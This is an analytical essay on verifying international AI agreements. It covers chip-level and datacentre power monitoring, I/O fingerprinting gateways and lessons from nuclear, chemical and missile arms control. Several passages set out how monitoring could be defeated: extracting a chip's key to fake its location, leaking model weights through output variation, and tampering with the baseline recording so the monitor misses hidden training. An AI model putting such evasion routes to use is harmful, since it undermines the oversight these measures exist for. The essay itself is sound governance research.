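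Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start work at once, counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Like Barnett, they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. They argue that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions, and governments may refuse to admit foreigners to data centres that do military work.

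Chips could also help to prove their location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. However, the method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted it could reply from somewhere else.

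### Recording what goes in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. Like Gubrud and Altmann's recorders, the gateways would send inspectors only hashes of the traffic, and the owner would keep the data.

When the inspectors later asked for some of the data, the owner would deliver that data to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the declared work and compare the results. If one record in 1,000 were false, a random check of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

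The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, so it avoids a problem that has troubled nuclear inspectors for decades. Passive splitters divide the light in the cables, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to alter it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, and neither can choose the outcome.

An owner could still smuggle data out by hiding it in the slight variations that can occur between an AI model's answers to the same input. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a centre with 200,000 chips could leak a large model this way in under three days, though they expect that making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The gateway also works only if the data centre has no other link to the outside. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but its designers think a small team could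 produce a demonstration version in a few months.

### Catching hidden training on one chip

In an experiment from November 2026, Kimpson tested a simpler device, a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*).

Other researchers had taught their detectors to recognise training from examples. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy this way. But when they disguised the training in ways the detector had not seen, it caught the hardest disguise only 48% to 88% of the time, until they added a special rule. Kimpson's program instead learned only what the declared work looked like: an idle chip, a model reading prompts and a model writing answers. It raised an alarm at anything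 else, so inspectors would not have to guess how someone might cheat.

On the test day, bursts of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes interrupted the declared work. The monitor detected all 188 that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

The method depends on the monitor learning from a recording of honest work. When Kimpson added a little training to the part of the recording that sets the alarm level, the monitor missed hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording on the owner's chips.

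False alarms could also be a problem at scale. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. The true rate may be much lower or higher, since Kimpson tested one chip, a small model and only half an hour of a model writing answers.

A meter for the whole building would produce fewer alarms to investigate. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computing and communication between chips, which creates a rhythm visible in the power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from this rhythm. The strongest disguise they tested escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in small-scale tests, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same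 result. The power data was simulated. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), by the same authors, starts from the fact that every operation uses energy, so a building's electricity use limits how much computing it can have done, whatever the purpose.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley considers how such methods would work together in a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computing and forbid undeclared ones. Either country could still train any model it liked. The agreement would give them warning of each other's progress, so that neither had to prepare for a sudden leap by the other.

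Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Running at 40% of its top speed, one H100 chip would take about 8,000 years to reach it, and 50,000 of them together would take about two months.

National laws would require companies to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive limited reports, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for access to a site if something did not match. For example, a data centre with 60,000 chips provides 3.6 million chip-days over 60 days. If its owner declares a training run that used 3 million and says that answering users took another 500,000, the remaining 100,000 are far too few for a secret run above the threshold. But 30 data centres with gaps of that size would together have 3 million unexplained chip-days, which is enough. The secretariat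 would therefore have to account for chip use across the whole country.

The agreement could fail if a state has chips at undeclared sites, or spreads a training run over many small sites or other countries. Owners might also misreport their work. Better training methods might produce a powerful model below the threshold, and a finished model can gain abilities without new training if it uses more computing time on each question. A violation might also be discovered too late. Daley writes that catching it provides "information, not a warning" once the owner has trained and copied the model.

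People could reveal some of what the instruments miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends whistleblower rewards, interviews with researchers and short-notice inspections, similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which have never been used. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, but an engineer who reported on a secret state programme would risk far more than a banker does.

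All this assumes that both governments want the warning. Daley points out that a country which expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival.

### Better monitoring as better spying

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. A rival might use reports on chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are, or how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. AI makes such inferences easier, and the rival can store the reports and analyse them later with better software. A state could therefore lose more secrets even if inspectors saw nothing new.

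He expects this to start a cycle. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. The rival asks for more access, and opponents at home cite the remaining doubt as a reason to reject the agreement. Satisfying those opponents would require even more intrusive monitoring.

In the simple model, better monitoring software can lead a state to refuse an agreement it would otherwise have signed. Suppose a state has B = 10 and L = 40, and monitoring gives p = 0.85 and D = 3. The expected loss is 0.15 × 40 + 3 = 9, which is less than B, so the state signs. Better software raises p to 0.9, but it also lets the rival infer more from the same reports, which raises D to 7. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 40 + 7 = 11, which is more than B, so the state refuses.

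Daley proposes monitoring that separates information about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected. If this kept D at 3, the better software would reduce the expected loss to 7. The Princeton warhead experiment followed the same principle, and Cankaya and colleagues come close to it by giving inspectors only hashes. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether such filtering would work against a determined state. Nobody has measured how much a rival could learn from compute reports either, so the danger he describes is plausible, but its size is unknown.

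### Can verification bring an agreement about?

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful and think that effective verification "could be a catalyst for international agreements". This might be so because, as Baker and colleagues explain, governments may refuse to limit their own AI while they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same. In May 2025, when an interviewer asked US vice president JD Vance about pausing AI development, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Koopmanschap and Barten add that good monitoring would make an agreement less burdensome. If inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden work, a state does not have to switch off its data centres to prove it is complying.

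Both views can be right, because they apply to different methods. A method that raises p without changing D can only make agreement more likely, whereas one that raises both can make it more or less likely. Low-disclosure designs therefore deserve priority over those that only improve detection.

The history of nuclear test bans gives the hopeful view limited support. The partial ban of 1963 fits it, but a complete ban has not entered into force despite better seismology and the Group of Scientific Experts' long preparation. Scher and Thiergart themselves assume that governments have substantial political will, so in their account verification helps willing governments agree but does not persuade unwilling ones.

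Independent research programmes supported both Kimpson's work and that of Gargiulo and Kulp, and neither paper acknowledges government money. If Washington or Beijing saw verification as the main obstacle, it should be eager to fund experiments like Kimpson's, which are cheap by military standards. However, intelligence agencies may be doing similar work in secret.

### What it would miss in military AI

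An agreement on large training runs would do little about autonomous weapons, even if it worked perfectly. Eight H100s running for a month do about 1/12,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold, and an army could use a cluster of that size to train a program that recognises tanks. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known language models with less computing power than that, and he knows of no method that could find all such clusters. Once installed in a drone, the program runs on a small processor that satellites and electricity meters cannot detect.

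Armies also want large models, for example to analyse intelligence and suggest targets. Monitoring could warn a rival that a new model was coming, but it could not control what an army did with the model afterwards. Barnett points out that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and that nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

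Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules that states might one day verify by identifying which models run in large data centres. Inspectors would then need access to the data centres that armies most want to keep closed. Barnett sees the START inspections as a precedent for such intrusive access but doubts that leaders would accept it today. The START inspectors also had an easier job, since they counted missiles and did not have to examine the software that guided them.

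### How long monitoring will remain useful

Training methods keep improving, so developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Even at the lowest estimate, hidden clusters could soon be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

| When | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
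|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| In two years | 33 days | 325 days | 9 years |
| In five years | 1 day | 12 days | 120 days |

Progress may slow, and splitting a training run across many sites adds some cost. But satellites can reliably find only the largest clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while for some years the supply of new chips will stay concentrated enough to monitor.

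Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations, one of the more precise monitoring tools, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If work began now, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if developers keep getting better at spreading training over many sites.

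Barnett sees no clear point of no return and advises governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and paying for research on monitoring. He and his colleagues want governments to be able to halt AI development, so they have a reason to stress urgency, but Ansari reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the engineering. The urgency also depends on the agreement's purpose. A ban on a particular dangerous ability becomes harder to enforce each year as developing that ability takes less computing power. An agreement that only gives warning of the most advanced models could last longer if those models still need very large data centres.

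## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Researchers are improving methods for monitoring AI chips, although no government has yet agreed to let others monitor its chips. Seismic methods for detecting nuclear tests likewise advanced faster than diplomacy. In the other cases, any change usually began with politics.

| Case | Could outsiders detect violations? | What would checks have disclosed? | What did the strongest states want? | Outcome | What changed first? |
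|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Rarely, since autonomy is in the software | Targeting software | Russia and the United States wanted no binding rules | No treaty, more drafting until 2028 | Politics: the American position hardened in 2025 |
| Sealed records of attacks | Routine cheating perhaps, staged operators no | Tactics, possibly war crimes | No major power asked for them | Nobody has built the recorders | Neither |
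| Attribution in Libya | The attacker usually, the machine's role hardly ever | The attacker's own logs | Turkey, the supplier, gave investigators little help | Unresolved | Neither |
| Testing of AI weapons | Rare failures only after thousands of trials | The conditions in which a weapon fails | Washington wanted speed | National rules only | Politics: Washington cut its test office |
| Nuclear test ban | Underground tests poorly in 1958, nearly all tests now | Secret test sites | In 1963, an end to fallout but not to underground tests | Partial ban in force, complete ban not | Technology |
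| Missile treaties | Missiles yes, stored warheads no | Missile designs, bases and factories | Mutual limits, from about 1970 to 2020 | Limits for five decades, none since February 2026 | Both together for SALT, politics for the INF Treaty |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical fairly well at declared plants, biological hardly | Trade secrets and biodefence research | To give up both, but with inspectors only for chemical weapons | Two bans, one of them with inspectors | Politics |
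| Rules without inspectors | Landmines yes, the purpose of a laser hardly | Nothing, as nobody inspected | To keep landmines and give up blinding lasers | The major powers joined only the laser ban | Politics |
| Monitoring of AI chips | Large data centres yes, small clusters no | The pace and methods of AI research | Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted limits | No agreement | Technology |

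Good detection was neither sufficient nor always necessary for an agreement. Seismographs can detect nearly every militarily useful nuclear test, yet the comprehensive test ban is not in force. The biological weapons ban has been in force since 1975, although nobody can properly verify compliance. Technology had more influence on the terms of agreements than on whether states reached them. Negotiators counted silos because satellites could photograph them, and they left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

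The wishes of the strongest states match the outcomes much better, but this is partly because observers infer a government's wishes from what it did. ABC News describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop AI weapons, but the main evidence for that is their resistance to a treaty, which is what their wishes are supposed to explain. Nine cases are also too few to show how often each obstacle matters. Two studies of larger sets of cases give technology and secrecy much more weight.

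### Monitoring that reassures without endangering

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that agreed to hold back equally could save money without changing the balance between them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rivals seldom do this because inspectors who search a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a government could remove that fear by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time.

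In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. The attempt costs k and has a chance a of succeeding before the rival can react. Success would bring a gain of G, compared with the punishment for being caught. If the attempt succeeds, the rival sees the new weapon. If it fails, the rival still finds out with probability p. Either way the rival ends the deal, whose benefits to the first state are worth at most S, the costs that the two sides save by having a deal. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, the first state can be trusted to keep its word if

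[a + (1 − a)p]S ≥ aG − k.

With the invented values a = 0.2, k = 2 and S = 20, the rival must be able to catch at least 37.5% of failed attempts if the weapon would bring a gain of 60, and at least 75% if it would bring a gain of 90.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. Past some point, inspections reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. Since it can't credibly promise not to use what it learns, the other state won't let the inspectors in. If this point comes at 60%, the two sides can agree on any level of monitoring between 37.5% and 60% when the weapon is worth 60, but on none when it is worth 90.

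In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else. That result depends on the political assumption that both sides would rather avoid the cost of arming. A government that expects autonomous weapons to save money and soldiers' lives, whatever its rival does, may see little to gain from a deal even with perfect monitoring.

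### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman apply the model to three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. (The trade-off itself caused only some unknown part of that spending.)

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It nevertheless kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to bring about his overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam,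 but their conclusion assumes that proof would have satisfied a government already working against him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. One minister worried about showing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

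Coe and Vaynman's Cold War case is the INF talks, which succeeded after the United States settled for narrower inspections and proposed a sensor that revealed little about permitted missiles. The sensor was a real technical improvement, but the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Soviet bases held much the same secrets as before, but Gorbachev's government considered those secrets less worth protecting.

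How severe the trade-off is therefore depends partly on politics, and it can get worse even if the inspections stay the same. When Putin suspended New START in 2023, he complained that the West wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help.

Earlier scholars, including Gallagher, saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes are so bitter only because each state refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks. The nuclear test ban is a difficult case for them. Seismographs can monitor tests from abroad while revealing little else, and the National Research Council found that a state that cheated would gain little from tests too small to detect. By their reasoning, the United States should have ratified the treaty, but it has not. They could answer that the major nuclear powers had stopped their test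 explosions by 1996, so states got most of the restraint without the treaty.

### Twenty-four technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look for the technical causes of the trade-off. They examine 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to satellites, and split some into periods, for a total of 29 episodes. They rate each episode on two dimensions.

One dimension is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. The ratings depend on what the equipment looks like, how factories make it, where armies deploy it and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. When the two uses look alike, states need closer monitoring, which is the detection problem. The other is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use worsens the disclosure problem, because an inspector checking one kind of drone may learn about many other systems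 that share its parts or base.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian equipment | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites. States limited both. | 16 episodes, including warships, tanks and artillery. Many limits, without inspectors or with restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell from civilian equipment | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Limits on three. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970. One agreement, the biological weapons ban. |

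Nuclear technology shows why the second dimension matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, so outsiders need inspectors to tell which it is doing. But an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, and most governments can accept that. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose civilian and military versions look alike and which are also widely used, so that closer checks are both necessary and too dangerous.

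Their best example is the effort to ban anti-satellite weapons. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for, and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspectors. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Armies had come to depend on satellites for targeting and navigation, and companies relied on them for communications and shipping.

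The superpowers discussed a ban in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but never reached agreement. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The United States refused, but could not work out how to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because too many other systems could attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much. In the last round, American officials stressed the need for inspections but were unwilling to accept their risks.

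The timing makes the failure to limit anti-satellite weapons strong evidence for a technical obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987, so hostility alone cannot explain that failure. But they may have wanted to limit some weapons more than others. Reagan wanted missile defences, some of them in space, and a broad ban on anti-satellite weapons could have restricted them.

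### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI will look alike from outside, inspectors would need access to the inner workings of the software, and armies will use AI in so many systems that such access could expose almost anything. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, because the effects of an action are easier to observe than the possession of a program. They acknowledge that, under this approach, nobody can respond until the damage is done.

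Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, agree that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but think states may be able to limit particular uses. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats success as more likely the more states want an agreement and the more feasible it is. This allows for both explanations but makes the prediction much less definite.

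Vaynman and Volpe's rules for choosing cases weaken the definite prediction. They include only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They leave out enabling technologies such as electricity and satellite navigation because states have had little interest in mutual restraint over these, and including them would exaggerate the effect of technology. Yet they describe AI as an enabling technology. If controls on AI in general fail, the 29 episodes can't rule out that the reason is that governments never wanted them. The prediction is better supported for armed drones, which are among the cases.

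### How far the evidence goes

Vaynman and Volpe study the effect of technology with all else equal, and they acknowledge that many other factors matter. Their results can therefore show that a technical obstacle exists, but not that it is bigger than a political one. They suggest that power and domestic politics may matter a lot when the technology is easy to monitor and much less when it is not. Testing this would require the same careful ratings of what governments wanted in each episode.

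The ratings depend on judgment, because the researcher decides which signs matter most when they conflict. Air defence, for example, counts as widely used even though it is expensive and low cost is one of the signs of wide use. Under the instructions, researchers also note whether people at the time worried about distinguishing military from civilian equipment. A government that dislikes a treaty has good reason to voice such worries, so its complaints could influence both the rating of the technology and the explanation of why the talks failed.

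Experts also read the same history differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I after the failed freeze of 1964. Vaynman and Volpe say it succeeded because missiles and space rockets had come to look different, and that better satellites had little to do with it. The two studies also differ on how effectively inspectors policed German disarmament after the First World War. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the system worked. Vaynman and Volpe describe inspectors who faced 7,000 factories, struggled to tell military machine tools from civilian ones, and missed a company making artillery disguised as railway work.

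The numbers are also small. States reached agreements in four of the 11 episodes in which military and civilian equipment looked alike, and only one of the four concerned a widely used technology. If wide use made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Vaynman and Volpe rely more on the records of negotiations than on such counts. But they treat the one exception, the biological weapons ban, as support for their theory because it is so hard to verify. A simpler reading is that governments can agree even in the dead zone when they don't much want the weapon.

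### When a government changes

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman examines the politics that the two earlier studies mostly hold constant. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. She argues that such agreements become more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes a country's rivals less sure of its intentions.

This can happen in two ways. States that trusted each other without a formal agreement may hedge by writing one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expected each other to cheat may risk an agreement if it includes strict inspections. For example, a government that sees a 90% chance that the other side is determined to cheat will not negotiate. At 50%, an agreement may be worth the risk, but only if inspections limit the loss from cheating.

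Vaynman's main example of taking a risk is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had their own doubts about Reagan, who had been weakened by scandal and by his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts helped the treaty. However, Gorbachev's rise not only created uncertainty but also brought to power someone who wanted a deal, and a single case can't show which of the two mattered.

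In Vaynman's theory, politics matters more than technology, though technology still matters. A new leader can change a rival's expectations overnight, even though sensors and armies stay the same. But if nobody has worked out how to inspect by then, the opportunity may pass. This helps explain the seismologists' long preparation before the test ban talks of the 1990s.

Military AI has not followed the pattern so far. The 2025 change of government in Washington made the United States less willing to join even non-binding texts. Vaynman claims only that such changes help on average. Putin and Xi have led Russia and China throughout the Geneva talks, so rival states have had little reason to revise their expectations of either country.

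### Four kinds of rule

Some agreements deny countries access to a technology, while others ban a weapon, limit its numbers or restrict its use in war. The differences between these types are large for military AI. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, separates them. Vaynman and Volpe pool them, so they count a 1925 ban on using poison gas alongside treaties that limit what states may own.

**The use of autonomous weapons.** Rules on behaviour work best when the behaviour leaves visible traces. Poison gas leaves injuries that doctors recognise, but a drone that chose its own target leaves the same crater as one that an operator steered. Negotiators could instead restrict something visible, for example by banning all loitering munitions over cities, but that would also cover remotely controlled weapons, so armies would have to give up more. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar choice between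 the world wars, when banning the production of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check but would have meant losing the benefits of cars and lorries.

In Geneva, politics blocked even a modest proposal. According to Løvold, by the Thursday of the November 2026 conference the draft said that a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". This would have required little that states don't already claim to do, but Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate". Three weeks earlier, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold (2026) cites in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* as a sign of broad support for controls on AI weapons.

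Both obstacles fully apply to a ban on owning autonomous weapons, since the major powers want the weapons and guard the software. Detection is also harder than Vaynman and Volpe's ratings suggest. They ask whether observers can tell military equipment from civilian, but inspectors enforcing this ban would have to tell autonomous military drones from other military drones. Two such drones may differ only in their code, whereas the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles at least carried different warheads.

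**Nuclear command.** Under Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a promise like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, can hold without inspectors. If a state would gain nothing by handing that decision to a machine, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the state will keep its promise even if nobody can detect cheating. This reasoning is weaker for early warning and military advice, where faster analysis might give one side an advantage.

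Coe and Vaynman compare two ways of limiting nuclear weapons. One is to ban the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, which takes a long time and happens at a few large plants. The other is to ban turning that material into weapons, which could be done quickly at any of many military bases. Training a leading AI model is also slow and limited to a few large sites, while installing a finished program in a drone, like making a weapon from fissile material, could be done quickly at many bases.

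In their appendix, however, Vaynman and Volpe rate computer chips and high-performance computers as widely used and hard to tell apart by purpose. Large data centres are easy to find, but the same building may serve banks and an intelligence agency, so both comparisons are fair. The agreement that Daley describes would cover every large training run, so nobody would have to tell military runs from civilian ones, but the disclosure problem would remain. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could monitor compliance and report only on that, though the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq shows why a government might refuse.

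The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers another model. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors watched reactors and centrifuge plants closely but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They argue that fuller access might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept, and that partial access may have been enough. A similar agreement on AI would open commercial data centres to inspectors and leave military ones closed. Governments would have to monitor the military sites with satellites and chip records, since those sites would be the obvious places to cheat.
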